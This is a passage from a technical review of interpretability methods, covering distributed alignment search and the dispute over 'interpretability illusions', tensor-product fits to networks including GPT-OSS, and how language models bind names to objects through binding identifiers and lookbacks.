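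The table gives the accuracies for the pair-comparing network. The rotation results are for layers of 16 neurons. "Unit search" is the best result from trying groups of neighbouring neurons, and "nearest units" is the assignment to single neurons that comes closest to the learned rotation.

| Hypothesis | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness of both pairs | Learned rotation | 100% | 57% | 50% |
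| | Unit search | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| | Nearest units | 73% | 56% | 48% |
| Sameness of first pair only | Learned rotation | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| | Unit search | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| | Nearest units | 60% | 50% | 49% |
| Identity of first item | Learned rotation | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| | Unit search | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| | Nearest units | 46% | 47% | 48% |

In the first layer, both variables are present and can be changed separately, but they lie along directions that don't align with the neuron axes. Someone who examined only individual neurons would have missed them, even though ReLU gives those axes a special status. But the search for units wasn't exhaustive. It reached 60%, while the nearest units reached 73%, so some scattered set of neurons might do better still.

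Geiger and colleagues tested the rotations on the same swaps they had used to learn them and reported the best of three runs, which probably overstates the method's accuracy. But the same procedure scored only 52% for the identity of the first item, so the freedom to rotate can't by itself explain a score of 100%.

They also checked whether "first pair equal" was really a single variable. A layer could store the two items separately, and swapping both would then have the same effect as swapping whether they were equal. So they learned a second rotation inside the subspace they had found and tried to swap only the first item. Accuracy was 51%, which suggests that the network had discarded the items and kept only whether they were equal.

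The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace that seemed to store whether the first word implies the second, with 100% accuracy. A second rotation then split this subspace into the two words, with 97–98% accuracy. The subspace held a pair of words, and a later part of the model presumably computed the relation between them.

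### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

The freedom to pick any direction also makes it possible to pick a misleading one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero.

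Now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). For a single direction of length 1, the DAS formula becomes

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is a perfect result by the usual measure, but the swap did not change the third unit. It used information from the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. It also created a vector that no input could produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tries to reduce this risk of such interventions.

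Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 passes on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that attention in later layers uses this to pick the other name. It had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, the block of ordinary neurons that follows the attention step.

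Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name's position in that MLP and in the residual stream, the running total to which every attention step and MLP adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name leads on average, which is the aim of the swap.

| Swapped activity | Lead removed | Predictions flipped |
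|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer, and removing the disconnected part of that direction, which can't influence the output, eliminated most of the effect. Neither warning sign appeared in the residual stream, but there the disconnected part is only approximated as whatever three important attention heads can't read.

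This problem can arise easily in a transformer. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They therefore expect misleading directions in most MLPs between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream.

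### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label. They pointed out that the check for a disconnected part also flags the third unit in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). A swap with the connected part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

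That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output is 5. But the misleading direction then passes too, because its connected part points the same way. So neither version of the check distinguishes the good direction from the bad one in this small network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

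Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating its hidden layer gives the misleading direction the same role as the third unit. They argue that real models are different because a similar rotation would have to mix activity from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Their argument therefore depends on treating the boundaries between those components as meaningful. They defend this by pointing out that attention and MLPs tend to do different jobs, and that it would be surprising if almost every MLP contained strong signals that happened to cancel out.

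The two groups also read the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues argued that because the swap flipped only 4.2% of predictions, DAS found nothing in the MLP and there is no illusion to explain. They noted that a swap can halve the lead of the model's answer without changing that answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if swapping it removes nearly half the lead, even if that swap flips few answers by itself.

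A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is harder to defend. They found directions that made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but learned each one from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction might do no more than return the source's answer, and that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on different ones.

The practical disagreement is small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they flipped about 70% of predictions through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because everything that later layers receive at that word must pass through it, so no signal can bypass the swap.

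### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but a network could store a variable along a curve or in some other non-linear form. The definition of a successful alignment allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

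- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The first four hold at least approximately for many language models. The proof relies on the step where the map has to turn a swapped combination of coordinates back into ordinary activity. An unrestricted map can turn each combination into whatever activity makes the network produce the predicted answer, so the map can contain the algorithm even if the network contains nothing like it.

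A map that exists in theory could be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one on the pair-comparing task. They replaced the rotation with a reversible, non-linear neural network. Accuracy with a rotation fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but accuracy with the non-linear map was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent loss of the two variables after the early layers therefore holds only for variables that a linear map can reach.

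More worryingly, the most flexible map scored over 80% on an untrained network. The hypothesis that the network stores the first item still scored about 50% with every map, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to find it.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and the task of completing sentences with the right name. The algorithm under test stores which of two orders the names appear in. Of the models tested, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learn the task. But the non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, which starts to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the beginning, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly as the model's own performance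 did.

That last result makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't give an argument for this intuition. Researchers who consider only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, but dropping the restriction lets them confirm almost any hypothesis.

### Which limits and tests help

Allowing only linear maps is the simplest precaution, and for large language models it may lose little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. But linear maps can mislead too, as the copying network shows. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps link unrelated features into an imitation of the variable being sought. In one case, the gender of a sentence's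 subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this than more flexible linear maps, but they failed on tasks that needed the flexibility.

Testing on new inputs catches maps that have only memorized their training examples, but the new inputs have to differ in the right way. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data, although the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry digit in two versions of a model doing four-digit arithmetic. On 64 new pairs of problems, the learned swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. They had done little better on the pairs used to choose between them, so the search had probably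 not found the carry.

Running DAS on an untrained network shows how much of a score the method can produce by itself. Geiger and colleagues had already tried this with random networks that solved the pair task no better than chance. DAS achieved nothing with small layers, but its accuracy rose once the layers were far larger than the input. They took these results as a sign that DAS can't create behaviour from nothing. The results also mean that a good score from a very wide layer should be compared with the score from an untrained layer of the same width. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics showed "activity" in a dead fish. It argues that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem, because more than one explanation often fits a network's activity. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*,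 addresses the statistical side with estimates that remain valid however long a researcher keeps testing swaps.

Baselines don't show which of several good explanations is right. Smith ran into this identifiability problem when different templates could produce nearly the same digit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state what they are estimating and which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. A successful swap shows that changing the swapped activity changes the output under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that the same mechanism would operate on other inputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

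This makes it important to test explicit rival explanations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that checked whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Each network used one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each algorithm and measured how well one network's activity could be linearly transformed into another's. On their similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The method can therefore suggest that two networks work differently even when nobody has described either algorithm, but it can't identify the algorithms.

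In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of rivals to the choice between units and directions. They recommend treating that choice as a hypothesis instead of settling it in advance, and checking what stays the same when training starts from different random weights. Geiger and colleagues' three runs don't provide this check, because each run restarted only the search for a rotation, on one fixed network. Sutter and colleagues later trained their own network on the pair task and again found that rotations worked much better in the first layer than in the third, so the result doesn't seem to be peculiar to Geiger and colleagues' network.

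## Lists and sentences held in one vector

The pair-comparing network had to keep two yes-or-no variables separate, but a network that repeats a list backwards has to store every item with its position, often in a single vector. If it added up one pattern per letter, "C A" and "A C" would give the same vector, which is the binding problem again. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a general solution in the late 1980s, mainly for networks with hand-designed representations. There is now a good deal of evidence that trained networks, including large language models, learn something close to this solution on their own.

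### Fillers, roles and unbinding

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treats a structure as a set of fillers, the things it contains, each paired with a role, the position it occupies. In the list "C A", C fills the role "first" and A fills the role "second". Every filler and every role has a vector. To represent one pair, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. It then adds up the results for all the pairs:

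structure = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

The simplest case has one number per filler. Let A = 1 and C = 3, and give the first position the role vector (1, 0) and the second position (0, 1). The list "C A" is then

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

This is an ordinary slot code. Each role has its own unit, so an observer reads the list by looking at the first unit and then the second.

Now change the role vectors to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The same list becomes

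3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 3)

An observer who still read this vector slot by slot would mistake it for "A C". Dot products with the role vectors recover the correct list, "C A", since 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3 for the first position and 1 × (−0.8) + 3 × 0.6 = 1 for the second. Smolensky calls this step unbinding.

The method works the same way when fillers are vectors. Suppose cats is (2, 1) and dogs is (1, 3), with the two role vectors above used for subject and object and the verb left out. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (0.4, 2.2, −1.8, 2.6) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (−1, 2, 1, 3), whereas plain addition would give (3, 4) for both. The subject of the first sentence can be found by taking the dot product of each half of its vector with the subject role vector, (0.6, 0.8), which gives 2 and 1, the vector for cats.

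Plain dot products give exact answers here because the role vectors are at right angles and have length 1. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), "C A" would be (3.6, 0.8), and the dot products would give 3.6 and 2.8 instead of 3 and 1, because each letter would also affect the result for the other's position. The observer can correct this by using different vectors for reading, in this case (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which give 3 and 1 again. Smolensky proved that such reading vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence requires at least as many role units as roles in use.

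### Slots as a special case

In the slot code version of this scheme, each role has its own unit or group of units. Smolensky showed that most earlier network designs for structured data fit the scheme, and sorted them by how localized their representations are. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, had a separate pool of units for each of seven letter positions and a separate unit for each letter within each pool, so both the letter and its position were place-coded. An early version had the same seven pools but represented each letter as a pattern of features, so only the position was place-coded. The agent and object modules that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986 also have this form. In the fully distributed version of the scheme, both the filler and the role are value-coded, and every unit can take part in representing every item.

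With linear units, these versions behave identically, but damage affects them differently. If the first unit fails, the slot code (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), which loses C and leaves A intact. The rotated code (1, 3) becomes (0, 3), and unbinding gives 2.4 and 1.8 instead of 3 and 1, so the damage makes both letters wrong but erases neither.

The choice of roles matters as much as the choice of vectors. Suppose a network stores two lists, "a b" and "c d", by adding their vectors. If the roles are first and second position, the total is the same as for "a d" and "c b". If each letter's role is instead the letter to its right, the two pairs of lists have different totals, because the total for the first pair records that a stands before b and c before d.

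### Fitting the equation to a trained network

Smolensky argued in 1990 that even if networks one day learned to represent language without a designer, someone would still have to explain how they did it. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, turned his tensor-product scheme into a test for that purpose. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the test to language models and named it DISCOVER. Smolensky co-wrote both papers.

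The simplest target is a network with two halves. An encoder turns the input list into one vector, and a decoder produces the output from that vector. The researchers then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a hypothesis about the roles, such as "position counted from the left".
2. Write an equation that builds a vector from the fillers and roles: W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b. The filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b are all adjustable.
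3. Adjust them until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's, measured by squared error.
4. Remove the encoder, feed the equation's vectors to the unchanged decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

The matrix W allows for a network that has stretched and mixed the products, as the rotated example did. For one list-reversing network, the 2018 equation gave 99% correct outputs with W and 0.02% without it, even though the equation's vectors had the same number of entries as the network's. The structure was therefore in the vector as a whole, and individual units did not correspond to individual products of filler and role.

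The equation contains no recurrence and no non-linear function, so success is far from automatic. With roles counted from the left, for example, the vectors for four lists must satisfy

(Q M Z) − (Q S) + (V S) = (V M Z)

because the first-position Q and the second-position S cancel. An arbitrary encoder has no reason to obey this.

### Rival role schemes

Each way of assigning roles is a different hypothesis about the structure the network stores. McCoy and colleagues tried six in 2018, shown here for the list 3 1 1 6. In the tree, L and R mark the left and right turns from the top down to the digit.

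| Scheme | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| From both ends | 1st, 4th | 2nd, 3rd | 3rd, 2nd | 4th, 1st |
| Neighbours | start, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 6 | 1, end |
| Tree position | L | RLL | RLR | RR |
| No order | same | same | same | same |

They trained small recurrent networks on lists of up to six digits. A sequential network reads or writes the list from left to right, one digit at a time. A two-way network does so in both directions at once. A tree network follows a tree that the researchers build from the digits by a fixed rule. The table gives the percentage of lists for which the decoder's whole output was correct after the substitution, averaged over five copies of each network. "Interleave" means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

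| Task | Encoder / decoder | Left | Right | Both ends | Neighbours | Tree | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | sequential / sequential | 87.1 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 0.1 |
| Reverse | sequential / sequential | 6.2 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 0.2 |
| Interleave | sequential / sequential | 26.9 | 18.1 | 99.2 | 62.8 | 35.7 | 0.3 |
| Sort | sequential / sequential | 89.5 | 89.5 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 89.2 |
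| Repeat | sequential / tree | 5.3 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 88.1 | 0.9 |
| Repeat | tree / sequential | 70.8 | 33.0 | 86.5 | 59.5 | 52.9 | 0.7 |
| Repeat | tree / tree | 4.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 95.8 | 0.9 |
| Repeat | two-way / two-way | 9.7 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 12.8 | 0.6 |

The scheme that fits best depends on the task. A network that repeats a list mostly encodes positions counted from the left, one that reverses it encodes positions counted from the right, and one that interleaves needs both. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, the scheme that ignores order does about as well as the others. The decoder matters more than the encoder, since a sequential encoder paired with a tree decoder learns tree positions. However, the trees were built into the architecture, so the networks did not discover them.

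In 2026 McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with letters and four architectures. They trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and task (repeating, reversing or interleaving). For recurrent networks that reversed lists, counting from both ends reproduced the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. The average was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other, a transformer whose decoder could read only the vector at the first letter, which forced the whole list into that vector. The neighbour scheme did worse in all twelve despite having 729 possible roles against 21, so extra adjustable numbers don't explain the good fits.

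### Sentences in seven language models

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues got a weaker result with ordinary sentences. They fitted their equation to four existing networks that turn a sentence into a vector, and checked how often a classifier gave the same answer for the equation's vector as for the original. On most tasks, including word order in the equation made little difference. The exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, agreement for SPINN, a network built around syntax trees, was 76% with tree positions and 58% without order. For Skip-thought, a network trained to predict neighbouring sentences, every scheme scored 36% or 37%, little better than guessing among three answers. The researchers suggested that these networks mostly store which words occur, because their training seldom rewards more than that.

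Modern language models produce one vector per word (or piece of a word) in every layer rather than one for the whole sentence, so the 2026 study used the vector for the full stop. The full stop is the first point where the whole sentence is available, because these models only pass information forwards. The researchers examined five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. They trained a small transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector, then gave it the equation's vectors instead.

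Sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" could be reconstructed perfectly in every model and layer, both from the original vectors and from an equation with the roles subject, verb and object. Lists of three to five nouns could usually be reconstructed exactly more than 85% of the time from the original vectors, and almost as often from an equation whose roles were positions counted from both ends. Using the previous word as the role, which gives 301 roles instead of 12, did much worse.

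For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on counting words from both ends worked clearly better than roles based on syntax. This surprising result held even when the researchers trained the small transformer to output a parse tree, so the vector at the full stop seems to hold word order and not much syntax. The equation's vectors were also, surprisingly, easier to read than the model's own. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, the small transformer reconstructed 96% of sentences from the equation's vectors and 71% from the model's.

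McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's vectors follow the filler-role pattern imperfectly and that the equation supplies a clean version of it. They favour Smolensky's 1988 view that neural networks only approximate symbol systems. The explanation is plausible, but the result also shows that a high score doesn't mean the equation's vector closely matches the model's. The equation starts from the actual words and their true positions, so it can restore information that is blurred in the model's vector. What the equation leaves out might be noise, or it might be information the small transformer didn't need.

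### Replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS

A separately trained reader can't show that a language model itself uses the structure. The researchers therefore ran a harder test on GPT-OSS, with six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They fitted one equation per layer and used the equations' outputs to replace the model's vectors in all 25 layers, for every part of the prompt that varied. GPT-OSS then had to produce its answer from these substitutes.

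The best scheme assumes that each word's vector holds that word and all the earlier ones. Each role combines the earlier word's position with the current word's, as in "subject noun, as stored at the verb". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. Schemes that assume each vector holds only its own word did worse, so the vectors carry information about earlier words. On the sentence tasks, a scheme that counts positions and ignores grammar did almost as well as the best one.

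The study is about the form in which GPT-OSS stores structure. It provides little evidence about how the model works out the grammar, because the researchers wrote the rules that assign each word its role, and the equation starts from those roles.

### Moving "clever"

Because the equation is a sum, an observer can edit one item without changing the others. In the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", for example, an observer can subtract the term for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add the term for "clever" as an adjective of the object. If the model relies on this structure, it should then behave as though the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Soulos and colleagues introduced such edits in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019).

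Unlike the rotations in DAS, these terms are fitted to the network's vectors without considering the effects of edits, so an edit is less likely to succeed by exploiting a dormant pathway.

On the small letter networks the edits worked almost perfectly. In GPT-OSS, the researchers tried 31 kinds of edit, with an average success rate of 90.3%. These are some of them:

| Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|
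| Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Change which function a program calls | 95 |
| Move an adjective to another noun | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2 |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8 |

The last three are from the present-tense task. Some of these changes require others. For example, when a relative clause moves from a singular noun to a plural one, its verb has to become plural too, and GPT-OSS made that change.

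The researchers also tried editing only the vectors of the changed words. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector, while information about its role is also spread over the vectors of later words.

An obvious doubt is whether the edits just move words to a different place in the line. To check, the researchers paired sentences such as these:

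- The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, an edit moves "popular" from fifth word to eighth, so that it describes the librarian. But the grammatical change differs, because the librarian is the object in the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would work on the other. For this pair, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. Over all the pairs, matching edits succeeded at least 94% of the time. Mismatched edits succeeded 7% of the time or less in 12 of 16 cases, but between 38% and 61% in the other four, all of which involved relative clauses. Grammar clearly matters, but word order also has some effect in some constructions.

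### Pairs the equation has never met

A less interesting explanation for all these fits is that a network might store a separate, unrelated pattern for every combination, one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". The equation could fit such a network too. If every filler and every role has its own unit, their tensor product has one unit per pair, and W becomes a lookup table with an arbitrary vector for each pair. This problem is a milder version of the one with over-flexible maps.

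To rule out the possibility that the network stored an unrelated pattern for each pair of filler and role, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the equation. For instance, the fitting data had no list with C in third place, though it included C in other places and other letters in third place. If the patterns were unrelated, the equation would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. The best strategy for n withheld pairs would then be to assign the n leftover items to the n empty places at random, which is right once in n! tries, or 17% of the time for three. The researchers also ran the test on models whose internal workings they knew. The test succeeded on those that combined fillers and roles systematically and failed on the others.

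Nearly all the networks passed. Results for the full stops were well above chance in all seven models, except in the first layer of some. In GPT-OSS, the equation handled two unfamiliar pairs perfectly or almost perfectly in the code and sentence tasks, and correctly 94% of the time in syllogisms. The two failures were ordinary transformers that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. With two unfamiliar numbers, the arithmetic score was 43%, below the 50% expected from random placement. The model's handling of numbers may therefore be less systematic than the good arithmetic fits suggest.

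Success often depended on a penalty that pushes the equation towards using fewer dimensions. On full stops with five unfamiliar pairs, three language models scored 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. These scores, like the GPT-OSS percentages above, come from the withheld pairs that the researchers used to choose the penalty's strength, so they may be slightly too high. The seven models' above-chance results come from a final test on other pairs. The earlier fits, made without the penalty, could evidently be close to a lookup table, and only the penalized fits are evidence against that explanation.

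The test also withheld the pairs only from the equation, but the network's own training had included them. Networks often do badly on combinations absent from their training, and may fail to handle "hedgehog" as an object if it appeared there only as a subject. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might learn to represent familiar combinations systematically without learning to build new ones.

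### What a good fit leaves open

A role scheme can fit a network well and still include distinctions the network doesn't use. An equation with roles counted from both ends can do anything that one with roles counted from the left can do, by giving the same vector to every role with the same left-hand count. So a near-perfect score for the both-ends scheme doesn't show that the network encodes position from both ends. Testing that would require removing distinctions from the equation until the score dropped. The researchers left this test for later because they wanted to know whether any filler-role equation fits.

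Researchers can also test only the role schemes they think of. The role learning networks of 2019 ease this limit by learning roles from the data. The 2026 study returned to roles chosen in advance, to examine how a network stores structure without also having to discover what structure it stores. This was possible because the study's lists, programs and sentences came from templates with known grammar, whereas free text has no ready list of roles.

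Poor fits are harder to interpret. No scheme fit the two-way networks that repeated lists. These networks might have used untested roles or a different kind of code. They might also have had no consistent method, since they repeated only 83% of lists correctly. In the 2026 sorting experiments, the best scheme for the standard transformer reached 87%, and the researchers could not say whether the roles were wrong or the structure was only approximate.

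The fitting procedure can fail as well. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues analyzed a list-reversing network using two other ways of combining a filler with a role. One was circular convolution, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length and is the basis of holographic reduced representations. With 60 numbers per vector, it scored 96.4% when roles were positions counted from the right, but 6.6% when positions were counted from both ends. Roles based on both ends can always reproduce those based on the right alone, so training had missed a good solution.

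The other alternative multiplied the two vectors entry by entry. With 60 numbers per vector, it scored 99.2% and 99.3% on the same two schemes, as good as the tensor product, with about a fifth as many adjustable numbers as the standard version. This is expected because the major proposals of this type, including holographic reduced representations and binary spatter codes, are all special cases of the equation once it includes W, so the equation could fit a network that used any of them. A good fit is therefore evidence that the network combines each filler with its role by multiplication and adds up the results, as all these proposals do, but it doesn't show which proposal the network uses.

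## Who has what: how language models pair names with objects

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model has its own vector, so the model rarely has to rely on a single vector, although a full stop's vector can hold a whole sentence. A token's position in the prompt is therefore a kind of place, like a location in GLOM. In the prompt "Ann has the pie, Ben has the tea. Who has the tea?", "pie" is the fourth word, so its information starts in the fourth vector. But any word can come fourth, and all the vectors use the same units, so the word's identity is value-coded.

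Separate vectors distinguish the pie from the tea, but they don't encode who has which. The model has to store that pairing somewhere and retrieve it to answer the question.

### Selection by matching vectors

The model uses attention to find the object paired with a name. As in Slot Attention, learned matrices produce queries and keys, and the score for a match is their dot product divided by √D. Here every token has a query, a key and a value, which is what other tokens receive from it. A softmax over the tokens available to a given token turns its scores into weights, and it receives the sum of their values multiplied by those weights. Suppose the question is "What does Ben have?", and earlier layers have given "pie" the key (1, 0), for Ann, and "tea" the key (0, 1), for Ben. If the query is (0, 4), and we leave out √D, the scores are 0 and 4 and the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, so the output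 is almost entirely the value for "tea". If the prompt had mentioned Ben first, the same query would have matched "tea" in its new position.

An ordinary unit always takes its input from the same units in the layer below. With attention, the match between queries and keys determines where the input comes from, so the source can change with each prompt. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, want networks to hold knowledge about abstract variables that different instances can fill, like the arguments of a function in a programming language. They list attention among the ways designers already build assumptions into networks. The assumption they associate with attention is equivariance over permutations, which means that reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs.

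That is true of attention by itself, but language models also need word order. Many use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) compares attention to a soft version of Smolensky's unbinding, with keys as roles and values as fillers. As with Smolensky's role vectors, the fillers mix when the keys are far from perpendicular.

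### Binding identifiers

For the match to work, something at "tea" has to connect it with Ben. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, a binding identifier. Their main prompts placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They hypothesized that the vectors are simple sums:

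name vector = f(name) + b(k)

country vector = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, f and g represent the words, and b(k) and c(k) represent the identifier. Unlike two locations in a GLOM island, Bob and Thailand don't need similar vectors, because b(k) and c(k) can differ. Attention only has to be able to match Bob with Thailand.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b with several swaps. When they replaced the vectors at "France" with those of the first country in another prompt, the model paired Alice with the new country. They also used RoPE to change the vectors' apparent positions. Moving the two names past each other hardly affected the answers, so the pairing didn't depend on the positions of the names' vectors.

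The most direct test used the average difference between second-country and first-country vectors over 500 prompts. Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves an estimate of c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference to the first country's vectors and subtracting it from the second's should swap the identifiers, so that the model pairs Alice with Thailand. The table shows how often the model still gave the original pairing, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

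| Identifiers swapped | Asked about the first name | Asked about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets restored the original pairing, as the hypothesis predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The identifiers also carried over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, identifiers taken from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and 33% for guessing. However, a model answering multiple-choice questions seemed to attach each label directly to its option, without an identifier.

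The averaging also cancels anything specific to particular names, so this method would miss a link such as "this country belongs to Alice". It keeps only what all first pairs have in common, which is their position in the order.

### Looking back with a pointer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses such order labels, which they call ordering IDs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. They propose that the model puts one copy of a label next to information it may need later, and another at the token where it will use that information. The first copy acts as an address and the second as a pointer, and attention matches the two.

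In one story, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. In a second story, Carla comes first and pours tea. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second story into the first, using the interchange interventions described earlier. In layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, this changed the answer from coffee to beer, which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector evidently encoded "the first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the story it was given. After layer 56, the same swap produced tea, because by then the model had already retrieved the word "tea" from the second story.

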